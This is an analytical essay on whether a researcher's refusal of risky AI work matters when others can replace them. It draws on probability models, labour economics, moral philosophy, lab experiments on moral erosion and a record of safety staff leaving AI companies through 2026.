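A company that decides to drop a precaution still needs someone to do the work without it. Suppose a manager asks a researcher to make a model better at hacking before the team has a reliable way to contain it, and the researcher refuses. The manager can abandon the task, change it to meet the objection, or give it to someone else.

If a colleague takes over, the researcher may move to other work in the same company and can still argue against the project. If the researcher resigns, the company loses an internal critic and will probably hire someone more willing, because people who object to the work are less likely to apply and a manager who has just been refused has reason to ask candidates whether they would do it. The new hire then faces the same choice without an established reputation in the company, and may never learn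 why the researcher objected. A developer whose AI systems could do the task would not need to find a willing replacement.

### The chance that someone accepts

Suppose n people are qualified for a task, and each would accept it with probability q, whatever the others decide. Each refuses with probability 1 − q, so all of them refuse with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one accepts is:

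1 − (1 − q)^n

If 20 people are qualified and each has a 10% chance (q) of accepting the task, the chance that at least one accepts is 88%. If one of the 20 permanently rules out the task, that chance falls only to 86%. In a specialism with three qualified people, the same decision lowers it from 27% to 19%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, applied this formula to people who all want to serve the common good. Each person estimates a project's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The *unilateralist's curse* is that a harmful project happens if even one person overestimates its value enough. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of overestimating it enough to go ahead. With five people, the chance that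 at least one goes ahead is 58%, while a majority vote would approve the project only about 3% of the time.

A researcher who takes over a task that several able colleagues have refused should treat their refusals as evidence against doing it, since nobody in this model is greedy or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when any one of four people could act alone, and good and bad projects are equally common, each should act only if a project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral.

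The unilateralist's curse can also apply to refusals. If a project needs every member of a team, the most pessimistic member can stop it, so the team will block some good projects. Deferring to colleagues would also have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that one might also count the views of outsiders, and that people may remember successful lone acts better than unsuccessful ones.

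The 88% figure depends heavily on people deciding independently. Researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so they will often accept or refuse together. Suppose half of all risky tasks look plainly dangerous, and each person has a 2% chance of accepting one, while the other half look tolerable, and each person has an 18% chance of accepting one. The average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 20 people accepts falls to 66%.

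A refusal can also make other researchers less willing to do the work. If one researcher's objection cuts each of the other 19 researchers' chance of accepting from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one accepts falls from 86% to 62%. A manager can counter this by offering a bonus. Many tasks also need more than one person. If this one needs three of the original 20 researchers, and each has a 10% chance of accepting, the chance of finding enough people is only 32%.

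### How much work is lost

Employers can also replace a researcher who refuses by raising pay to attract more work from others. How much of the lost work they replace depends on two *elasticities*, which measure how strongly researchers and employers respond to a change in pay. When pay rises by 1%, researchers offer S% more work and employers want D% less.

Suppose cautious researchers withdraw 1% of the labour in their field. Employers compete for the people who remain, and pay rises by r%. Other researchers then offer S × r% more work, which reduces the shortfall, while employers make do with D × r% less. Pay stops rising when the remaining shortfall equals the reduction that employers accept:

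1 − S × r = D × r

This gives r = 1 ÷ (S + D). Total work falls by D × r, so the share of the withdrawn work that is truly lost is:

D ÷ (S + D)

If, for illustration, S is 0.9 and D is 0.3, pay rises by about 0.83%. Other researchers then replace three quarters of the withdrawn work, and the remaining quarter is lost.

| Situation | S | D | Share of withdrawn work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
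| Scarce talent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Employers who will pay almost anything | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% |

A researcher's refusal matters more when few people have the same skill, because higher pay can't quickly produce more of them, but it matters less when the employer will pay almost anything to outbid others for those few. Both conditions probably hold at AI developers, at least for their most senior researchers, so scarcity alone does not show that a refusal would achieve much. High pay also draws students and physicists into the field over several years, so a refusal may delay work even if it cannot prevent it.

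Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for AI researchers. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, warns in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* that economists have measured few of them for particular occupations. It cites two studies of how readily nurses respond to pay at a single hospital. One put S between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. If D were 0.3, the share lost could be anywhere from 7% to 75%. In a comment on Kuhn's essay *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, guessed 20% to 80% for ordinary job markets.

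Some employers do not fit the formula. If a profession has a fixed number of training places and a queue of applicants, as the British bar does, one person's refusal changes only who gets the place. At the other extreme, Kuhn says the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone it finds who is good enough, so a refusal there would leave it one person short. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that such a firm's standard is not really fixed, because as people leave a field, firms can profitably hire candidates they would once have rejected, which offsets part of the loss.

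### How a workforce becomes less cautious

Repeated departures can change a company even if it replaces everyone who leaves. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 researchers are cautious. Each year a third of the cautious ones leave, nobody else does, and 15% of the replacements are cautious. After three years, about 11 of the 100 would be cautious.

In the first year, 10 cautious researchers leave and an average of 1.5 of their replacements are cautious, which leaves 21.5. In the second year, about 7.2 leave and 1.1 arrive, which leaves 15.4. The number of cautious researchers has almost halved in two years, although nobody has changed their mind. The chance that a randomly picked team of five includes at least one cautious person falls from about 84% at the start to about 56% once only 15 remain, so someone is less likely to object to the next risky task.

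The example overstates the decline because it assumes that only cautious people leave. If a tenth of the others also left each year, some of their replacements would be cautious, and the number of cautious researchers would eventually settle at about five instead of falling towards zero. The company could keep that number at the original 30 only if about 59% of its first year's recruits were cautious. That would be difficult if, as seems likely, people who worry about the work avoid applying.

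Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, described this effect in groups such as cults and mailing lists. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. He argued that the most sceptical members similarly leave a group first after a scandal or a failed prophecy, so the group can become more fanatical even if no individual does. His evidence is anecdotal, and later writers have tried to debunk one of his sources, *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic study of a flying-saucer cult.

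Yudkowsky added that the people who stay may also change, because they hear arguments mainly from one side. In a company, this would add to the effect of changes in who works there. He advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once the most extreme critic leaves, a more moderate one becomes the oddball.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

A researcher who knows all this may decide that refusing is pointless. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that reasoning in an essay, *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons while admitting that it would be better if nobody did. The scientist's argument has four premises:

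1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. That person will do at least as much harm as I would.
3. My refusal will do no good in any other way.
4. An act that makes the outcome no worse is not wrong.

If all four are true, taking the job is not wrong. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, because someone else can always be hired for that job too.

The calculations above show that someone else might do all or only part of the work. 80,000 Hours once used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for presenting the argument too simply. He wrote that it shows a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and that a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm even if the effect were halved.

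A replacement may also be worse at the job, because employers usually offer it to the best candidate first. A less able replacement may slow a dangerous project down, but a less careful one may run it with fewer checks. The full effect of a refusal also includes what happens at the job the replacement leaves.

Glover thought the scientist's claim about other effects was the easiest to attack. Someone who turns down weapons work can do useful research instead and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Colleagues who respect the refuser may think less of the work. Their reactions can start what Glover called a spiral, in which each refusal makes the next more likely, much as votes for a small party persuade other people that it can win. Nobody can tell in advance how many refusals it would take. Glover also admitted that these effects may be too weak to matter for an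 obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other job in prospect.

Glover gives another reply for harms that build up gradually. A hundred bandits each want to steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. To avoid hurting anyone noticeably, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, if 100 engineers each bring a dangerous model's release forward by an hour, it comes out about four days early, and each engineer is partly responsible. But this reasoning does not settle the case of an engineer whose replacement would have saved the same hour.

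Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not settle the matter either. If "that" means working on chemical weapons, it would obviously be bad if everyone did it. But the scientist can describe the act more fully, as taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the question then leads to the same answer as asking what difference the scientist's own choice makes. Glover rejected versions of the test that ignore what other people will do, because following them can have terrible results, such as when one country disarms while its enemies do not.

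The last premise is a moral claim, and better estimates of replaceability cannot settle it. Todd objects that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Glover names a similar view after the novelist Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover mostly rejects this view, because a person who refuses to take part in a wrong can leave other people worse off. He thinks we can admire someone's character and still believe they made the wrong choice.

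The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons and knows that the next candidate would do it with far more zeal. Williams held that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. A researcher who agrees with Williams might refuse even if a replacement could start immediately.

### Refusing together

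Researchers who refuse together are harder to replace because their refusal removes people who would have stepped in. In the example of 20 qualified researchers, the first person to refuse the task lowers the chance that someone accepts it by about 1.4 percentage points. If the other 19 have already refused, the last person lowers it by 10 points. If 15 refuse together, the chance falls from 88% to 41%.

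A group that covers only part of the field achieves much less. If the cautious 30% of researchers all withdrew, and S and D stayed at 0.9 and 0.3, total work would fall by only about 9%. Pay would rise by about 35%, which would also tempt members of the group to return to the work. To have a large effect, the group has to include most of the people who could do the work, or persuade those outside it not to take the jobs its members left.

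In 1974, American microbiologists collectively agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. A pause of several months that ends with a meeting is easier to join than an open-ended refusal. To refuse collectively, AI researchers would also have to recruit colleagues at rival companies and in other countries, some of whom do not think the work is dangerous.

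### The case for staying

A cautious researcher who stays may do the same work more safely than a replacement would. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013), an article about taking controversial jobs to donate the pay, gives the example of Oskar Schindler. He ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Few people think he should have left the factories to someone else.

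A researcher can compare staying and leaving by estimating how much of their work would go undone if they left, and how much more dangerous the rest would be if a successor did it. If a quarter would go undone, leaving lowers the danger only if the successor's work would be less than 1.33 times as dangerous. If three quarters would go undone, that threshold rises to four times. On this measure, careful people who are easy to replace have the most reason to stay. People who are hard to replace have more reason to leave, but they can also bargain for changes first, because the company would lose more if they left.

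Staying also slows the composition effect. An insider can see test results that outsiders never will, and can make it easier for a hesitant colleague to object. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he left a large charitable funder to help design Claude's character. He promised to leave Anthropic if he came to think the job was doing too little good or limiting what he could say.

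### The case for leaving

People who stay to restrain a project also advance it. An excellent researcher may add some safeguards but speed up the work enough that the harm outweighs their benefit. The company can also point to such people as proof that it takes the danger seriously. If they left, they could work for a regulator or an independent testing group, which may have more trouble finding good staff than a rich developer.

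The job may also change the person. MacAskill accepts that people in lucrative careers can burn out or absorb their colleagues' values, and suggests publicly declaring one's intentions so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against joining frontier developers, argues that these companies favour research that leads towards superintelligence and have financial reasons to play down the long-term dangers. It predicts that people who join will become as unable to stop as the companies are. A researcher with valuable shares and friends on the team would be poorly placed to notice this happening.

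Secretly undermining the work from inside, as Schindler did, would be hard in an AI company. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job and secretly works as slowly as possible without being fired. The scientist has to lie constantly, which is hard to confine to one part of life, and self-disgust may eventually wear them down. A researcher who disagrees openly avoids the lying but gives the company a reason to move them elsewhere.

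Leaving also makes it easier to speak freely. A former employee can support laws the company opposes without clearing the text with colleagues, though confidentiality agreements may still limit what they reveal. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A quiet resignation does little to create that climate, because colleagues and the public may never learn the reason for it.

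These arguments apply differently to different jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls working at one an important option for people who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but warns that it can do substantial harm and that they should probably avoid some roles. Being easy to replace reduces the harm of staying for someone who makes models more capable. It also reduces the benefit of staying for someone who works only on safety, provided that the company would hire another safety researcher. If the company would cut the post instead, all of that person's safety work would be lost when they left.

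## Experiments on competition, replaceability and moral restraint

Glover's scientist took a weapons job, reasoning that someone else would do the work anyway. Economists have tested how many people act on this reasoning by offering volunteers money to cause actual harm. They have also looked at who takes such work when others turn it down. Most of the volunteers were students or people recruited online, and none of these experiments studied AI researchers.

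### Mice and markets

In a 2013 paper in *Science*, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had people choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Of 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46%) took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 26 of 36 sellers (72%) were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with more traders, 76% were, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. When the stake was a coupon instead of a mouse, sellers gave it up about as often as people deciding alone. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

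The comparison had a flaw, because people deciding alone chose once while the sellers bargained ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the market and the number of rounds separately. In Zurich, 404 people chose between receiving up to 20 Swiss francs (CHF, worth about a dollar each) and letting the experimenters donate CHF 60 for a leprosy patient's surgery. This table gives the share who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for CHF 10 or less:

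| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition accounted for nearly all of the gap that Falk and Szech had attributed to markets. The remaining difference of five points could easily be due to chance. But with only about 100 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a market effect of up to about 17 points.

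The ten-round figures count each person's least generous choice, and about 60% of those deciding without a market changed their minds at least once. By median choice, about 57% of people in both ten-round groups gave up the donation. So changes of mind explain part of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. Similarly, a manager who keeps asking the same researcher may need them to agree only once.

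*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024) reports an experiment in which people could profit at a buyer's expense. Participants behaved more selfishly when the instructions described a market, and less selfishly when they had to choose before knowing whether they would be the seller or the buyer.

### When one willing person is enough

When two people bargain over a mouse's life, either can save it by refusing, so neither can say that someone else would have killed it. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied groups in which people could say this. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each member could take €10, but if even one did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of the 124 people who each decided alone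 about one mouse.

The difference only just reaches statistical significance. The group of people deciding alone also has the same size and result as the one in the 2013 paper, so the two papers probably share a comparison group and are not independent evidence.

A second experiment gave a clearer result. People could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where the whole group's donation was lost if even one member kept the money, 58.3% of 120 people kept it. They then learned that their group had lost its donation, and in a second round 70.8% kept the money. The share hardly changed among people deciding alone.

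In another version, 240 people chose one after another and knew what earlier members of their group had done. About 32% kept the money in the first round while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% once someone had destroyed it.

Every group of eight in the mouse experiment lost its mice, but this would probably have happened even if being in a group had not changed anyone's behaviour. If each member has a 46% chance of taking the money, all eight will refuse in fewer than one group in 100. The excuse that someone else would do it mainly increased the number of people who took the money. It could affect the outcome more in a small specialist field where most people would refuse if the decision were theirs alone.

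People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter took the money much more often. That belief is convenient for somebody who wants the money, so Falk and colleagues checked for self-deception by asking 87 uninvolved people to estimate how often one participant's choice in the charity experiment would be decisive. Their average estimate was close to the participants' own, and both were far too high. In the mouse experiment, about 18% of those who were certain their choice made no difference still refused the money.

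*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) provided stronger evidence that such beliefs change behaviour. Participants traded for profit in markets where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. Some trades did a lot of harm for a tiny gain. When each person could make only one trade per round, 16% attempted such trades. This rose to 32% with a limit of three trades, and to 83% when any one trader could supply the entire market, so that nobody could reduce the harm by holding back.

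Removing the limit also let each person trade more, which makes the 83% hard to interpret by itself. In extra sessions, however, Ziegler and his co-authors gave traders selected information about earlier sessions, and traders who were led to expect more trading by others traded more themselves. Groups of people with middling scruples behaved just as badly, so the result was not driven by a few unscrupulous people. Traders rated the trades about equally inappropriate in every market, which means many traded knowing that most people would condemn it.

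Ziegler and colleagues also found some moral erosion in the market with one trade per person, even though people in the comparison group repeated their decisions just as often. This conflicts with the Zurich result, and the effect of markets themselves remains unsettled.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs, with 18,123 participants in all. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each. In the competitive version, they earned an extra £0.70 if they reported more than a rival, which gave them more reason to lie. Other teams measured gifts to charity or generosity to fellow players.

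Competition made behaviour worse by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If half of a group would behave well without competition, an effect of this size would lower that share to about 47%.

Results differed between designs far more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs rated more highly by other teams showed no clear effect on its own. Huber and colleagues concluded that a single design provides little evidence about the general question. This is also a reason for caution about the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

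In the mouse experiment, being in a group of eight worsened behaviour by roughly 0.3 on the same scale. This suggests that replaceability has a stronger effect than competition alone. But the evidence on replaceability here comes from only a few designs, and the average across 45 varied ones might well be smaller. Huber's participants also competed online for small sums against strangers, whereas AI developers have known their rivals for years.

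### Who takes the work that others refuse

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, first compared people's ratings of how immoral various industries were with about 33,000 to 48,000 Swiss wage records from 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on the set of industries and who rated them. The researchers adjusted for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other factors, but weapons and tobacco companies may also pay more for reasons the data do not capture.

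They therefore created a labour market in the laboratory. The 240 participants first played a game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense, and 27.5% lied. They then competed for jobs as advisers. In some markets the job was to give honest advice, while in others it was to recommend an option that would cost the client money and deprive UNICEF of a malaria treatment for a child, and to claim it was the best choice.

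Almost everyone applied for the honest job, and its wages fell towards CHF 2.90. The dishonest job paid CHF 2.58 more on average, and the gap did not shrink over 15 rounds. People who had lied in the first game applied for the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, while the others applied in 62%. Employers also filled fewer of the dishonest jobs, so refusing did reduce the harm.

A second experiment, with 354 people, removed that effect. Each market had four jobs, and computer-controlled workers filled any that people refused. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move CHF 0.60 from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun controls. A worker could give up CHF 0.20 of pay to cut the transfer to CHF 0.40. Someone who cared only about results had good reason to take the job and reduce the transfer.

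Many of the more honest people still avoided the harmful job. In a given round, liars were about 21 percentage points more likely to get it, and in the last five rounds it paid about 1.6 times as much as a beneficial version. One participant walked out and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. The researchers think such people want to avoid doing the work themselves, or being seen to do it.

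The more honest workers may have made the outcome worse by staying away from the harmful job. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs combined, they paid to improve the result 40% of the time, while the liars did so 16% of the time. If those rates held in the harmful job, replacing an honest worker with a liar would raise the average amount moved from CHF 0.52 to CHF 0.57, or about 9%. The difference is small because the rules let each worker prevent at most a third of the harm.

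However, people who took the harmful job paid to reduce the damage in about 34% of cases, while workers in the beneficial job paid to do extra good in only 17%. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The harmful job's higher wages seem to explain part of the gap, since people with more money can better afford a good deed, and guilt may explain some of the rest. Willingness to lie in one game therefore imperfectly predicted how carefully someone would do a harmful job.

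### What carries over to AI researchers

These experiments depended on widespread agreement about what was wrong. In Zurich, 61 of 62 respondents expected most others to call it inappropriate to take the leprosy money. Only 11.6% of participants in the second labour experiment thought it ethical to shift donations to the National Rifle Association. AI researchers have no such consensus about whether building advanced AI is wrong. Some think that it will do enormous good, or that a careful developer should build it before a careless one does.

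A researcher who takes over a refused task may therefore care about the harm as much as the person who refused, but consider it less likely. In that case, replacing the person who refused makes the workforce more optimistic rather than more callous, much as shares end up with the investors least worried about disaster. Test results might change an optimist's mind, but would have little effect on someone who did not care about the harm.

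It also makes AI salaries hard to interpret. Developers pay a great deal for scarce skills, so high pay is not evidence that researchers find the work distasteful. Those who believe in a company's mission might accept lower pay, although the beneficial job in the second labour experiment paid no less than a neutral one.

Participants in the experiments gave up a few euros to prevent a definite harm, while a senior AI researcher might give up a fortune to reduce a small chance of catastrophe. In one version of the 2013 experiment, 27% of people refused to let a mouse die even for €50, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Markets Tempt*. This doesn't show how they would respond to a life-changing sum.

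Reputation probably affects AI researchers more than it did the volunteers in these experiments. In the mouse experiments, people collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew what they had chosen. Schneider and his co-authors showed participants' photographs beside their jobs, but mostly to strangers. AI researchers work in a small field where colleagues know who built what. A project those colleagues disapprove of will be harder to staff. Recruiters said that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of personal data. Reputation also gives researchers another reason to join a project if their colleagues admire it.

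Careers also last longer than 15 rounds. Over the years, researchers acquire shares, friends and responsibilities that make refusing harder, and they find out whether earlier refusals achieved anything. In the charity experiment, people became more selfish after learning that their group had lost its donation. A researcher who has seen an objection stop a project might become more willing to object again. Researchers can also talk to each other before they decide. The groups of eight had to choose simultaneously, without knowing what the others would do, so they could not agree to save the mice.

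## What happened when cautious staff left AI companies

AI companies have lost a series of researchers who objected to company practices, but the record only partly supports the concern that less cautious people replace them. In the best-known cases since 2020, companies closed or split up the critics' team more often than they handed it to someone more willing. No public evidence shows that any named successor was less cautious than the person who left. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence, though, because companies rarely announce who takes over a task or how that person does it.

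### Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm AI might do. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper warning that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, used a lot of energy and absorbed prejudices from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for staying. In December Google said it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of the company.

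Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, took over Google's research on responsible AI. Google kept building larger language models, but it did not release a chatbot to the public until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. Competition from ChatGPT, rather than the loss of its internal critics, made Google hurry.

Microsoft was already hurrying to release AI products when it eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers anticipate harm. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left seven. In a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining seven in March 2023, weeks after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The company did not replace them, though a separate Office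 of Responsible AI continued to set Microsoft's rules.

### The exit that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues in late 2020 after a dispute with its executives. They founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. At OpenAI, Jan Leike soon took charge of *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike, also a cautious researcher, resigned in protest three years later.

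Critics say the founders sped up the race by creating a strong new competitor. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with µ and e both at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. But this assumes the newcomer takes as many risks as the others. If it took none and still won a third of the time, the chance of disaster would be about 44%, below the 50% with two teams.

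The founders had also pushed for speed before they left. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He hoped a large lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before releasing it. The people who left worried about how OpenAI would handle powerful models, but they did not oppose building them.

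In Anthropic's defence, its founders would probably have gone on building such models at OpenAI. Anthropic also had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and held it back partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway, so Anthropic did not cause the first rush. But by 2026 Anthropic was big enough that OpenAI changed its product plans in response, and Anthropic has probably made development faster since then. Whether it has also made development more dangerous depends on how much more careful it is than its competitors.

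Others have since left OpenAI to found companies. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Investors will pay for a cautious researcher's skills even if the researcher has just left a developer.

### OpenAI's long-term safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He also said his team had sometimes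 struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint in public and called OpenAI's progress miraculous.

OpenAI closed the team and moved its other members into different research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment but left three months later for Anthropic, a competitor that Leike, who had also led the work, had already joined. Schulman said he was leaving to focus on alignment, so he does not seem to have been a less cautious replacement.

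Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that nearly half of the company's 30 or so specialists in long-term safety left that year. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate" about risk. If Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI's workforce probably became less cautious on average, unless the company replaced those specialists with equally worried people.

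OpenAI closed another team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left. His team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. Brundage wanted to work independently and had found it hard to publish some of his research, a problem others at OpenAI had also faced (Fortune, 2024). The team's economists went to work for OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. Within weeks, policy researcher Rosie Campbell also left, citing Brundage's exit and the team's closure. His departure had made hers more likely, as Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling predicts.

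Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their shares. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to model the race.

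### OpenAI's safety leaders in 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", then resigned in July after nearly nine years at the company. Ainauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he gave no single reason and that OpenAI named no successor.

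Days later, news came that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Heidecke's teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whom OpenAI made vice president of both research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

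OpenAI argued that people need to understand a model's abilities to make good safety decisions, and its dangers to make good research decisions (JRJ, *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职*, 2026). Its research chief, Mark Chen, said faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. The new structure could bring safety staff into projects earlier, but an executive who delays a model for more testing also delays her own researchers. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products sooner.

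Nothing suggests that Heidecke's successors care less about danger than he did. Glaese already led alignment, and Jain had led safety teams and later that month signed the petition for tools to slow AI development. But OpenAI did lose experience, since Heidecke had worked on safety there since 2021. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

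None of these four people is known to have quit in protest, and OpenAI was losing commercial executives at the same time. Fortune (2026) lists the head of its Sora video app, the head of enterprise sales and the chief executive of its applications business among those who left between April and July. A fair test would compare the departure rates of safety staff and other staff, but OpenAI does not publish those figures.

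### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's objection was much clearer. He worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in early 2026 because it took safety more seriously, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026). He resigned that September and left the industry.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the danger but believed they had to build it first because nobody else would be careful. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions rather than keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway".

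Coxon's case fits the replacement mechanism most closely, since he made models more capable and stopped because of the risk. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who does his work now, whether that person is less cautious, or whether his absence delayed anything. Anthropic has thousands of employees and can probably cover for one. Coxon may have achieved more by speaking publicly than by stopping work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company.

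### The bidding for researchers

Since 2025, developers have offered researchers very large sums to switch companies. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people received terms on that scale. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

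These offers fit the earlier assumption that top researchers are scarce and that developers will pay almost anything to get them. But hiring from a rival doesn't change the total number of researchers. It may hurt the rival's work, and the rival may have been more or less careful than the company doing the hiring.

Some researchers have also moved between companies more than once. Barret Zoph joined OpenAI in 2022, left for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in late 2024, returned in early 2026 and left again five months later. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines. Researchers whom a company attracts with money may still care about danger. Shengjia Zhao, for example, left OpenAI for Meta during the 2025 hiring spree, became its chief scientist, and signed the 2026 petition.

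Some data suggest that a reputation for safety helps a company hire. SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, only slightly above Google DeepMind's 78%, and at 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, which made its shares attractive, and OpenAI had more engineers to lose.

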